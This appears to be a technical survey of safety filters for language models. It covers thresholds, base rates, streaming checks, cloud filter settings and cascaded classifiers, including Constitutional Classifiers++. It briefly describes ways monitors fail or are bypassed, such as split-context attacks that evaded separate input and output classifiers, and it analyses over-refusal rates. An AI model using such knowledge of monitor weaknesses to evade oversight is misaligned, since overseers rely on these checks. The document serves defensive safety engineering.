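Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with an automated reviewer in *From Detection to Decision*. They tested three gates on 47,611 inputs for prompt injection, in which untrusted text contains instructions meant to redirect a model. The gates were two sizes of Llama Prompt Guard 2, and Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability in response to a developer's question. The gates sent uncertain cases to GPT-5.5, whose threshold the team had set so low that in calibration it missed no attacks but rejected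 98.6% of legitimate inputs. To get the whole system's miss rate down to 1%, each gate had to send more than 91.8% of inputs to the reviewer, and the system still blocked 41% to 46% of legitimate inputs.

The study's costs also depend heavily on the mix of test data. Lan and colleagues set the cost of a false positive at 1, a missed attack at 100 and a review at 0.5, values they call illustrative. At the 1% miss rate, the three systems cost between 1.35 and 1.39 per input. Blocking every input without running any model would have cost 0.12, because only 11.8% of the inputs were legitimate. Lan and colleagues warn against applying these costs to a deployed system, where attacks are far rarer.

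*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule also stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In the prompt-injection test, the errors were large. Jev scored 65% of the attacks below 0.5, with an average score of 0.16. The larger Prompt Guard missed 93% of the attacks and gave those it missed an average score of 0.01.

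### Most flags are false when harm is rare

Take a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and a gate that catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. It produces 95 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so only 8.7% of its flags are correct. The general formula, with *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, is:

```
share of flags that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)
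```

When *π* is small, *f* matters far more than a few points of *d*. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies the formula to detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are synthetic, 57% of one detector's flags are correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble whose false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of language models as citation checkers, reports that at a 2% base rate, about 24 of every 25 entries GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms.

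A gate can be worth having even when a high share of its flags are false. In the example of a million requests, the 95 true flags prevent harm worth 95*H* and the false ones cause harm worth about 1,000*c*, so the gate is worth having if *H* is more than about 10.5 times *c*. If *H* is 1,000 times *c*, the gate prevents 95 times as much harm as its false flags cause. If its threshold is also at the break-even point, the flagged request closest to the threshold has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, even though 8.7% of all flagged requests are harmful.

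The choice between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard also depends on the base rate. On Huang and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 caught 215 more harmful requests than WildGuard and flagged 1,975 more harmless ones. On that test's mix, Llama Guard 3 is the better choice if missing a harmful request is more than about 9 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. If the error rates stayed the same in traffic with 1 harmful request in 10,000, a miss would have to be about 49,000 times as bad. Few categories of harm in a general chat product could justify that ratio, though help with a biological weapon might.

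### What a small flag rate means for one person

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that a later version of Anthropic's classifiers flagged 0.05% of production traffic when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 without acting on its flags. For a single question this is a very low rate. If every flag were false and independent of the others, the chance of at least one in a legitimate session of 100 requests would be:

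```
1 − (1 − 0.0005)^100 = 4.9%
```

About one long session in twenty would then be interrupted, which matters for coding agents that send hundreds of requests in an afternoon.

However, flags aren't independent, because they depend on the subject, and a specialist asks about the same subject all day. Kramár and colleagues' chosen probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of harmless security requests and 11.5% of harmless security conversations with several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier on the same data, flagged 0.3%, 14.1% and 19.7%. Experts had picked the single requests because they resemble attacks, so a security engineer's average request would presumably be flagged less often. Still, at a rate of 6.7%, ten such requests have about a 50% chance of producing at least one flag if each is flagged independently of the others.

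An average can hide this. Suppose 1% of users work in a sensitive field and have 5% of their requests flagged, and no one else is flagged. The overall rate is again 0.05%. Only about 1% of 100-request sessions contain a flag, fewer than the simple calculation predicts, but 99% of sessions by users in the sensitive field contain one.

Some of this imbalance is deliberate. Kramár and colleagues' weighted error gives a false positive a weight of 2 on a harmless security request and 50 on an ordinary prompt, because they consider occasional mistakes on security requests acceptable. A developer who sells to security teams would need different weights, or a separate threshold for verified users.

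### A gate with three zones

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested a cheaper kind of review, in which the filter itself checks the answer. Requests that Jev scored below 0.3 went straight through, and those at 0.9 or above were refused. For scores in between, the main model wrote an answer, and Jev scored the answer alone, without the request. The gate released the answer if its score was below 0.5.

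The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and the test had 970 prompts. Of these, 720 were harmful: 520 from AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, and 200 from XSTest, a set built to catch excessive refusal. The other 250 were harmless XSTest prompts, many of which contained alarming words. The last two rows of the table show thresholds the researchers later tuned on the same prompts so that each setup refused 4% of the harmless ones.

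| Setup | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Prompts needing answer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.2% | 1.2% | none |
| Single gate at 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% | none |
| Three zones, 0.3 and 0.9 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Single gate at 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | none |
| Three zones, 0.6 and 0.8 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

The original three-zone gate refused far fewer harmless prompts than the single gate at 0.5 and answered more harmful ones, mostly because its threshold for refusal was higher. Without the answer review, the system is a single gate at 0.9, which answered 6.5% of harmful prompts and refused only 1.6% of harmless ones. The review blocked 13 answers, seven to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones. A single gate at 0.765, with no review, did better than the original three-zone gate.

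Tuning all three thresholds together gave the three-zone gate a small lead. The lead disappeared when Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. The best three-zone setting had no middle zone. Both designs answered 2.8% of the harmful prompts and refused 14% of the harmless ones, above the 10% limit they had been tuned to.

"What is suicide?" scored 0.59 as a request, so the single gate at 0.5 refused it, but its answer scored 0.03 and the three-zone gate released it. A question about staging a massacre for a TV show scored only 0.41 as a request, but its answer scored 0.64 and the three-zone gate blocked it. On a question about choking an opponent in judo, Jev gave high scores to both the request and the answer. Checking the answer with the same filter takes little extra compute, but both checks can make the same mistake, whereas the cost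 model assumes an independent reviewer that is always correct.

The original thresholds also make little sense as a way to weigh errors against reviews. If Jev's scores were true probabilities and its reviews were always correct, thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9 would imply that a review is a tenth as bad as a false positive and a harmful release is a third as bad as a false positive. Nobody would choose those weights on purpose. The thresholds are better read as rough cutoffs on a score of unknown calibration.

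The study covers one small model, with answers cut off at 120 tokens, and one commercial filter that its owner can change. It also counts a harmful prompt as answered if the reply contains none of 14 refusal phrases. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found that six were safe. A larger model would write different answers and refuse different prompts, so the middle zone might be more or less useful there.

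### Guessing the cost of harm and the base rate

The cost rule gives an exact threshold, but two of its inputs are usually guesses. The table below shows the score at which a gate should block for different values of *H* and the base rate, with *c* fixed at 1. It assumes a detector calibrated on data in which half the examples are harmful.

| Cost of releasing harm | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful | 1 in 100,000 harmful |
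|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

If each guess could be ten times too high or too low, the right threshold could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.999. The two errors can also cancel if one guess is too high and the other too low, since overestimating *H* tenfold has almost the same effect as overestimating the base rate tenfold.

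The gate's own flags are a poor guide to the base rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a language model that checks the work of transaction agents, uses a standard correction for this. If the gate flags a share *a* of all traffic, then:

```
π = (a − f) / (d − f)
```

The checker in that study caught only about a fifth of the faulty patterns. At that detection rate, a reported fault rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%, depending on the false-positive rate. In one dataset the checker flagged nothing, which set no limit on the number of faults.

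Even with a good detector, the formula's estimate is unreliable when harm is very rare. The gate with 95% detection flags 1,095 requests per million, and with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the formula correctly returns 1 harmful request in 10,000. If the developer assumes 0.09% instead, the estimate doubles, and at 0.11% it falls below zero. A test on 100,000 harmless requests would still leave a standard error in *f* of 0.01 percentage points, as large as the errors in this example. Labelling a random sample of traffic by hand avoids the formula, but 10,000 labels would turn up about one harmful request, too few for a reliable estimate.

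*H* is even harder to estimate, because the worst outcomes have no track record. It also varies from item to item. In Elkan's example of card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that when costs vary by record, the threshold should vary too. A gate therefore needs at least one threshold per category of harm. A mistaken release in biology could be vastly worse than one involving profanity, which helps explain why Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked, though it later moved that boundary.

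Many developers set a threshold without estimating how much harm each kind of error would do. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set thresholds for several of the classifiers they compared so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A fixed flag rate is easy to measure and keeps comparisons fair, but it limits the inconvenience a gate causes without accounting for the harm the gate prevents.

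*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies formal guarantees for guardrail classifiers, uses two other rules. One maximises the Youden index, which is the detection rate plus the share of harmless items passed, minus 1. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, this amounts to setting *H* at about 10,000 times *c*. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful item, so that the gate misses none of them. This rule gives no weight to false positives, and a single mislabelled or unusual item can lower the threshold for everyone.

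Working backwards like this is probably the best use of the cost model. A product team may have no idea what *H* is, but it can say whether it would refuse 10,000 legitimate users to stop one harmful answer. It can also check how much its estimate of *H* matters, because moving a threshold affects only the items that score between the old and new values. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, the share of AdvBench prompts answered stayed near zero over a wide range of thresholds, so a bad guess about *H* would have made little difference there. On the harmful XSTest prompts, the share answered rose substantially as the threshold went up.

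## Checking before, during and after the answer is written

After choosing a detector and a threshold, a developer must decide when to run the check. An input check scores the request before the model starts, a streaming check scores the answer in pieces while the model is writing it, and an output check scores the finished answer. A later check has more text to score, but the user either waits longer or has already read part of the answer by the time it is flagged.

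### What an input check has to guess

An input check can stop a request before the model uses any computing power on it, but in most products this saves little. A gate that flags 1,095 requests in a million saves about 0.1% of the computing power used for answering, while the check itself runs on all million. The bigger advantage is that the model never writes the harmful text, so none can leak because the answer was stopped too late, as happened in Anthropic's jailbreak contest.

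An input check doesn't have to delay the answer much. The model can start writing while the detector checks the request, and the pipeline holds the text until the check finishes. If the check takes 0.4 seconds and the model writes 50 tokens a second, a flagged request wastes about 20 tokens.

An input check can block requests unnecessarily, because a harmful request doesn't always get a harmful answer. Li and Zhan built a dataset with 2,194 harmful requests, each pairing text with an image, and recorded a model's responses. The model gave a harmful answer to 1,347, refused 578, and answered the other 269 with a warning, legal information or something similarly restrained. A perfect detector of harmful requests would have blocked all 2,194, including the 39% that didn't get a harmful answer.

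The harm those unnecessary blocks do depends on what they replace. A user loses very little when a fixed refusal replaces the model's own refusal, but loses much more when they ask about self-harm and get an error message where the model would have answered with care.

### OutGuard and over-refusal

OutGuard (Li and Zhan, 2026) trains a classifier on each layer of a model to recognise harmful answers. Li and Zhan tested it on LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen 3.5, two open models that accept images. With LLaVA, the classifiers for 18 layers did well enough on validation data to get a vote. OutGuard releases an answer only if more than half of them, which means at least ten, classify it as safe.

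Five language models produced the training labels by grading each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A majority vote settled disagreements, and answers graded 3 or higher counted as harmful.

Li and Zhan compared OutGuard with four other gates. HiddenDetector compares the model's hidden states with a pattern associated with refusing. QGuard puts yes-or-no questions about the request to the model. LoD also trains a classifier for each layer, but to recognise harmful requests, and Li and Zhan tested a second version of it that they had retrained on OutGuard's data and labels. The fourth, ProGuard, is an output check. The table shows how many harmless but alarming-looking prompts from XSTest each gate refused:

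| Gate | Refused with LLaVA 1.6 | Refused with Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetector | 74% | 100% |
| QGuard | 100% | 100% |
| LoD | 88% | 100% |
| LoD, retrained | 71% | 100% |
| ProGuard | 78% | 78% |
| OutGuard | 58% | 63% |

OutGuard refused the fewest, but it still refused 58% of the harmless prompts, one of which asks where to buy a can of coke. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment, a plain input gate with its threshold at 0.5 refused only 10.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The setups differ, because XSTest contains only text and Li and Zhan had to generate an image for every prompt, but no general-purpose assistant could run with a gate that refuses so many harmless questions. The training data may partly explain the refusals. All its harmless examples were ordinary questions about pictures, so the classifiers had seen few harmless requests that sound dangerous.

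The comparison also overstates OutGuard's advantage, because the rival gates were weak. QGuard blocked everything in every test, which suggests that its threshold was badly set, so its results are not evidence about input checks in general. ProGuard did poorly even though it has access to the answer.

The measured gap is much larger on Li and Zhan's main test set. With LLaVA, OutGuard blocked 7% of the safe answers and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones, while LoD blocked 63% and missed 0.3%. But the "safe answers" include the model's own refusals and warnings, which make up 63% of that class in the full dataset. An input check that caught nearly every harmful request and passed nearly every harmless one should get about the same result as LoD. Most of the safe answers LoD blocked on this test were therefore probably already refusals or warnings.

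Retraining LoD on OutGuard's labels cut its figure from 63% to 11%, so most of the improvement came from the new training data and labels, and only a little from OutGuard's more elaborate classifiers. On data from unfamiliar sources, OutGuard blocked 21% of safe answers with LLaVA and 26% with Qwen, but missed under 3% of harmful ones.

OutGuard checks the finished answer, using the model's hidden states instead of the text. Li and Zhan describe it as deciding before the model produces its output, but their published procedure gives the classifiers the hidden states of every token in the answer, which exist only once the model has written it. OutGuard needs no separate guard model and takes 0.2 seconds per item on average, compared with 3.7 for ProGuard. However, it uses 1.37 GB of extra memory, about a tenth of what LLaVA itself uses, and saves none of the time or computation needed to generate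 the answer.

Other gates, such as HiddenDetector and LoD, use the same internal signals as OutGuard but assess only the request. Li and Zhan list five points at which a gate can collect evidence in a model that accepts images: the raw input, the encoded image and text, the image after its conversion into the language model's format, the language model's hidden states, and the final output. All three gates use the hidden states.

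### Judging half an answer

When a check runs on the finished answer, the user sees nothing until the whole answer is written. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds. Most chat products stream the answer to avoid this wait, but a check that runs during streaming has to evaluate incomplete text.

A detector tuned on complete answers will misjudge some answers that are still being written, flagging harmless openings and missing harmful ones. If a user asks about bleach and ammonia, an answer that begins by naming the gas they give off could continue with advice on ventilation or with instructions for making the gas. An answer that quotes an extremist slogan to rebut it looks worst in its first sentence. Developers can reduce these errors by training a probe on partial answers.

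The developer also has to choose how much text each check covers. Checking only the newest chunk takes little compute but can miss harm spread over several chunks that are each innocuous on their own. Rereading the whole answer so far at every check catches more but takes more compute. For a 500-token answer in chunks of 50, the detector reads 50 tokens, then 100, and so on up to 500, for a total of 2,750 tokens, or 5.5 times the length of the answer. A probe on the main model avoids most of this extra compute, since the hidden state at each token already reflects the text before it.

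When a flag arrives, the pipeline can withhold the rest of the answer. Some Claude models can instead pass a half-written answer to another Claude model. The application can also delete text already on the screen, but the user may have read or copied it.

### How long to hold the text

The pipeline can hold each chunk until the check has passed it, or show text at once and stop if a flag comes. Let *n* be the number of tokens in a chunk, *v* the model's speed in tokens per second, and *q* the duration of a check in seconds:

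```
text held:            first words appear after   n/v + q   seconds
text shown at once:   user sees at most          n + v·q   tokens before the stop
```

If a model generates 50 tokens a second and a detector takes 0.4 seconds to check each 50-token chunk, holding the text until the check ends delays the first words by 1.4 seconds, one second to fill the chunk and 0.4 to check it. After that, the text arrives in a burst every second and keeps pace with the model, because each check ends before the next chunk is full.

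If the pipeline shows the text at once, the user sees the most harmful text when a harmful passage starts with the first token of a chunk. The user then sees all 50 tokens of that chunk and the 20 that the model writes during the check, a total of 70 tokens written in 1.4 seconds. If the passage starts with the chunk's last token, the user sees only 21 tokens of it. The lag is the same in both designs, so the developer chooses whether the user waits or reads unchecked text during that time.

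Smaller chunks shorten the lag but require more checks. The table assumes a 500-token answer and a check that always takes 0.4 seconds, although checking longer text would take somewhat longer.

| Chunk size (tokens) | First words if text is held | Most tokens seen if shown at once | Checks per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 s | 30 | 50 |
| 50 | 1.4 s | 70 | 10 |
| 200 | 4.4 s | 220 | 3 |
| 500 (whole answer) | 10.4 s | 500 | 1 |

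At 10 tokens per chunk, a new chunk is ready every 0.2 seconds, so two checks have to run at the same time or a queue builds up.

These figures apply when the detector flags a harmful passage at the first check that includes any of it. If it needs to see the following chunk too, the exposure in the example rises from 70 tokens to 120. Holding text until it is checked then no longer blocks the whole passage, because the first part has already passed its check.

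Commercial settings cover much of this range. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), the default interval between checks for agents on Bedrock is 50 characters, or roughly a dozen tokens. Kong, whose gateway software sits between applications and models, lets developers set the buffer in tokens. Its *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes the same tradeoff between quick rejection and the number of checks. Kong's gateway checks only the input by default, so developers have to turn on output checks if they want them.

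### Azure, Bedrock and the Gemini API

The three big cloud filters differ in what they grade, what they block by default and how they report a block.

| | Azure OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main categories | Violence, hate, sexual content, self-harm | Those the developer configures, such as denied topics, word lists, harmful content and personal details | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content, jailbreaks |
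| Basis of the content setting | Severity | Detector's confidence | Probability of harm |
| Default | Blocks medium and high severity | Depends on the developer's configuration | Adjustable filters off for Gemini 2.5 and later |
| Caller gets, for a blocked request | Error 400 | Developer's prepared message | Error 400 with a reason code |
| Caller gets, for a blocked answer | Normal response, marked as filtered | Prepared message or masked text | Error 400, or an error event when streaming |
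| Streaming | Held by default, asynchronous optional | Held by default, asynchronous optional | No choice of mode in the safety settings |

Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default because it considers the models' own behaviour good enough for most uses, as Google's *Safety settings* explains. A developer can set each filter to block content with only a high probability of harm, a medium or higher probability, or a low or higher probability. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes separate built-in protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. These apply to every request and answer, and developers can't turn them off.

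Any customer can make Microsoft's filter stricter than the default or limit it to high-severity content. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn it off or have it label content without blocking it. Microsoft trained and tested the four main categories in eight languages, including English, Chinese and Japanese, and warns that quality may be lower in other languages.

The threshold rule multiplies the probability of harm, *p*, by its severity, *H*. Google's setting acts on *p*. Google illustrates the limits of this with an example in which "The robot punched me" may be more likely to count as unsafe, but a reader might find "The robot slashed me up" more severe. Azure's setting is closer to *H*. It lets a developer allow mild violence and block graphic violence, but it treats a borderline item and a clear one the same once the detector has rated both "medium". A developer on either service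 can directly adjust only one of these two factors.

Azure's labels can also mislead. The "Low" setting flags content of low severity and above, so it blocks the most, and Microsoft's page on the filter calls it the strictest configuration. But a table in Microsoft's overview of guardrails, its name for sets of such filters, labels "Low" the least restrictive and "High" the most restrictive, even though the same table describes what "Low" flags. A developer who followed those labels and chose "High" to tighten the filter would loosen it.

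Services report blocked answers in different ways, and an application has to handle each one. Google's current interface returns an error and none of the blocked content. The older interface, generateContent, returns a response with fields that give the reason for the block, so code written for one interface won't handle the other's blocks correctly. On Azure, an application can request several answers at once, and the filter may remove one and leave the rest.

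According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, Azure charges customers for evaluating a prompt even if the filter blocks it, and if the filter stops an answer partway, they pay for the prompt and every token generated up to that point.

Azure and Bedrock can each hold text until it has been checked or show it immediately. By default, each service buffers a chunk, checks it and then releases it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls this the synchronous mode. In the asynchronous mode, the user sees text immediately while the check runs in the background, and if the check flags something, the service blocks the text that follows. Bedrock can't mask personal details in this mode, presumably because the user would already have seen them.

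Microsoft guarantees that Azure's asynchronous signal arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. At four characters per token, that is about 250 tokens, well above the 70 in the example, and takes about five seconds to write at 50 tokens a second. In one of Microsoft's sample responses, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", the lyrics start to appear, and the copyright filter stops the stream only after the application has received nearly 1,000 characters.

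Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It recommends the asynchronous mode for internal tools or creative writing, provided that the application can remove text it has already displayed. Azure reports the character position up to which the text has been checked. An application could use this position to show unchecked text in grey, or to hold back only the last few sentences.

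This division is reasonable because the asynchronous mode suits harms that depend on the text staying on the screen. Seeing 250 tokens of profanity or song lyrics does little harm, and deleting them afterwards undoes most of it. With dangerous technical instructions, however, the first 250 tokens may be the useful part, and a user who has copied them doesn't need the rest.

### When a check doesn't finish

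Sometimes a check returns no verdict because the detector is down or too slow. The gate can then fail closed, treating the missing verdict as a flag and stopping the item, rather than fail open and let the item through.

Azure fails open, but a developer can make the application fail closed by discarding any answer that carries Microsoft's error note, "content_filter_error". With streaming, this works only if the application holds the text until it knows whether the check ran.

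It is less clear whether Bedrock and the Gemini API block an answer when a check fails to run. AWS promises that Bedrock's synchronous mode scans every chunk before the user sees it, which would imply failing closed, but it gives no rule for a scan that times out. Google lists error codes for content that its filters block, but none for a filter that fails to run. Developers therefore can't assume from either company's guidance that an unchecked answer will be stopped. A developer who needs certainty can run their own check as a separate step and choose how to handle a missing verdict.

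The cost model from the previous section also shows which way a gate should fail. Without a score, the best estimate of the probability that an item is harmful is the base rate *π*. The gate should then fail closed when:

```
π > c / (c + H)
```

Suppose 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful and a mistaken refusal does 1 unit of harm. If releasing a harmful output does 1,000 units, the expected harm per request is 0.1 for failing open and about 1 for failing closed, so the gate should fail open. If releasing it does 100,000 units, the expected harm of failing open rises to 10 and the gate should fail closed. The same product could reasonably fail open on insults and closed on biological weapons. Azure's four main categories mostly cover milder harms, so failing open is defensible for a general office assistant but harder to defend for a service used by children or people in crisis.

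Occasional random timeouts can let through far fewer harmful requests than detector errors do. If a million requests include 100 harmful ones and 1 check in 1,000 times out at random, an average of 0.1 harmful requests pass unchecked. A detector that catches 95% of harmful requests would miss about five of the 100. But long requests take longer to check, so if harmful requests tend to be long, more of them will pass unchecked. During a full outage, every request passes unchecked, and the share of requests that are harmful may rise if people who want to misuse the model notice.

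## Chaining a cheap check and an expensive one

Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every exchange (a request and its answer) with a second language model as capable as the first could double the cost of a service. Nearly all of the extra money would go to checking harmless text. A cascade costs less because a cheap detector checks every exchange and escalates only the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate detector.

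Because the first detector escalates exchanges instead of refusing them, its false positive rate can be much higher. Suppose it flags 10% of a million harmless exchanges. Used alone, it would refuse all 100,000. In a cascade, they go to the second detector, and if that detector flags 0.5% of them, 500 exchanges are refused, or 0.05% of the total. The other 99,500 use some extra computing power and perhaps cause a short pause.

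Human review is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds *k/H*, and the same rule gives the lowest useful setting for the first threshold. Suppose running the second detector is a thousandth as bad as a mistaken refusal, and releasing harm is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. If the second detector is reliable, escalation is then worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds one in a million.

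### What two stages cost

Let *c1* be the cost of running the first detector on an exchange, *c2* the cost of running the second, and *e* the share of exchanges that the first escalates. The average cost per exchange is:

```
c1 + e·c2
```

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of this kind at Anthropic on the way to the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its first stage cost about a third as much to run as its second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Setting *c1* to 1 and *c2* to 3 gives:

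```
first stage:    1
second stage:   0.10 × 3 = 0.3
total:          1.3        first stage's share: 1 / 1.3 = 77%
```

The team reports the same 77%. Running the second detector on everything would cost 3, so the cascade saves 57%. A cascade is cheaper than its second stage alone when *e* is below 1 − *c1/c2*, which is 67% here.

Most of the money goes to the first stage, so escalating less would save little. Halving *e* would cut the total by 12%, while halving *c1* would cut it by 38%. The team therefore replaced the first stage with something almost free.

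The new system was 5.4 times cheaper than the previous single classifier. Moving the second-stage classifier to a newer model and a more efficient pipeline cut costs threefold by itself, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. The formula predicts 3/1.3, or 2.3, but its inputs are round numbers, so the gap isn't surprising.

The formula also assumes that escalated exchanges are average in length. If long exchanges trigger the first detector more often, *e* should be the share of text that is escalated, which would be higher than the share of exchanges.

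### Why the first stage limits the whole chain

A harmful exchange that the first detector passes never reaches the second. If the first detector escalates a share *d1* of harmful exchanges, and the second flags a share *d2* of those, then:

```
share of harm caught = d1 × d2
```

If *d1* is 90% and *d2* is 95%, the chain catches 85.5%. A perfect second detector would raise that only to 90%, so developers set the first threshold low. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the first stage escalated the vast majority of the examples in their internal red-teaming data (attacks made to test a system). This threshold sent 10% of traffic to the second stage.

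Misses at the first stage are also hard to notice, because the second detector's records cover only escalated exchanges. A developer can look for them by sending the second detector a random sample of the traffic the first one passed, but that sample has to be very large when harm is rare.

### From two classifiers to an exchange classifier

In the 2025 system of Sharma and colleagues, the input classifier and the output classifier could each stop the exchange, with no cascade between them. Both were language models fine-tuned on examples that another model had generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, permitted content included explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content included how to acquire restricted chemicals. The output classifier predicted after every token whether the complete answer would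 be harmful, so it could stop an answer partway through.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to jailbreak a prototype, using ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got it to answer all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype refused far more legitimate requests than later versions did, and the 0.38-point rise in refusals was measured on a later version.

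In later testing, Anthropic found attacks that got past both classifiers because each one processed only one side of the conversation. An answer such as "Yes, but double the second quantity" could be about bread or a toxic gas, and a classifier can't distinguish the two from the answer alone.

The exchange classifier first scores the request alone. Then, while the model writes, it scores the answer in batches of tokens, together with the request and everything written so far. Caching keeps the computation manageable, since the classifier stores its intermediate results for text it has already read. Cunningham and colleagues used their existing input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, which worked on whole exchanges without further training.

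The exchange classifier took 50% more compute than the pair, because a Haiku-sized model now read the answers in place of a smaller one. The share of production traffic refused fell from 0.073% to 0.038%. Part of that fall may be due to the extra context, which can show that an answer is harmless as well as that it is harmful. But the two systems ran on different Claude models, so the refusal rates may also differ because users asked about different things.

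### A probe for unfinished answers

The final system's first stage is a linear probe. At each token, it reads the hidden states of all the main model's layers and computes a score *z*, the input to the sigmoid. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

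A plain probe that runs on every token of a streamed answer has two weaknesses. A single odd token can produce a very high score and stop a harmless answer. The probe also has to score unfinished exchanges, although its training labels apply to whole ones.

Smoothing addresses the first weakness. During training, the team replaced the score at each token with the average over the last 16 tokens:

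```
z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16
```

If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −2, the average is −1.4, which gives a probability of 20%. Without smoothing, that one token would have given 99.97%. Sixteen consecutive tokens that each score 2 average 2, which gives 88%. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse in the team's tests. In use, the probe mixes each new score into a running average, so it doesn't have to store the last 16 scores.

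The loss function deals with the second weakness. Suppose two answers to the bleach-and-ammonia question open with the same harmless sentence, but one exchange is labeled "harmful" because of how the answer continues, and the other is labeled "harmless". An ordinary loss treats every token alike, so it pushes the score of the shared sentence up for the first exchange and down for the second. The probe ends up scoring the harmless sentence near 50%.

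Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's loss by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

```
w_t  = exp(z̄_t / τ) / (sum of exp(z̄ / τ) over all tokens)
loss = sum over tokens of w_t × (cross-entropy loss at token t)
```

The temperature *τ* controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores, and the team set it to 1. The table shows three short exchanges, each scored at only three points.

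| Label of the exchange | Scores | Ordinary average loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −3, −3, 3 | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | −3, −3, 3 | 1.05 | 3.03 |
| Harmful | −3, −3, −3 | 3.05 | 3.05 |

In the first row, the probe rates the opening of a harmful exchange harmless and the ending harmful, which is what a streaming gate needs. The weighted loss barely penalises the low score on the opening, while the ordinary loss penalises it heavily. The second row has the same scores on a harmless exchange. The high score at the end would have stopped a legitimate answer, and the weighted loss triples the penalty. In the third row, the probe gives a harmful exchange low scores throughout. It still receives the full penalty because the weights always add up to 1.

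This matches how streaming works, because a gate can't take back a decision to stop, so a single high score ends the whole answer. Sharma and colleagues tried to capture this in 2025 by training on the highest score so far, but then only the highest-scoring token affects the update, which can make training unstable. The smoothed, weighted loss did better than that method in the 2026 comparison.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks when thresholds were set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats. It did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than one a third that classifier's size. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. This would have annoyed scientists if the probe were the only gate, but as a first stage it only sends more of their questions on for a second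 check.

### Why different errors help

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the production system runs a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

```
z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier
```

The first stage's score can therefore outweigh the second's. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier −2, the combined score is 1.3, a probability of 79%. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −4, the combined score is −0.7, or 33%. The near-equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, because a detector whose scores vary more widely changes the combined score more.

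A weighted average of detectors, called an ensemble, works best when the detectors make different mistakes. If two detectors have errors of the same typical size, with correlation *ρ*, averaging their scores multiplies the error variance by (1 + *ρ*)/2. At a correlation of 0.3, 65% of the variance remains, but at 0.9, 95% remains, so the second detector adds almost nothing.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than two external classifiers were with each other. All three were trained on the same kind of data, but the external classifiers read text, while the probe reads the main model's internal state. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let fewer attacks through than the two external classifiers together, and used less compute. The test may make the probe look better than it is, because the attacks came from earlier red-teaming,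 presumably against systems without a probe, so the attackers had no reason to look for its weak spots.

The ensemble can catch a harmful exchange that the probe alone would miss, but only if the probe scores it as at least mildly suspicious, because the classifier never receives exchanges that the probe scores as clearly harmless. Many exchanges score high enough to be escalated but not blocked, since the threshold for escalating is far below the one for blocking.

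### A month on live traffic

The finished system's 0.05% flag rate comes from a shadow deployment (a trial without blocking) on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, or about 110 for every exchange the system flagged.

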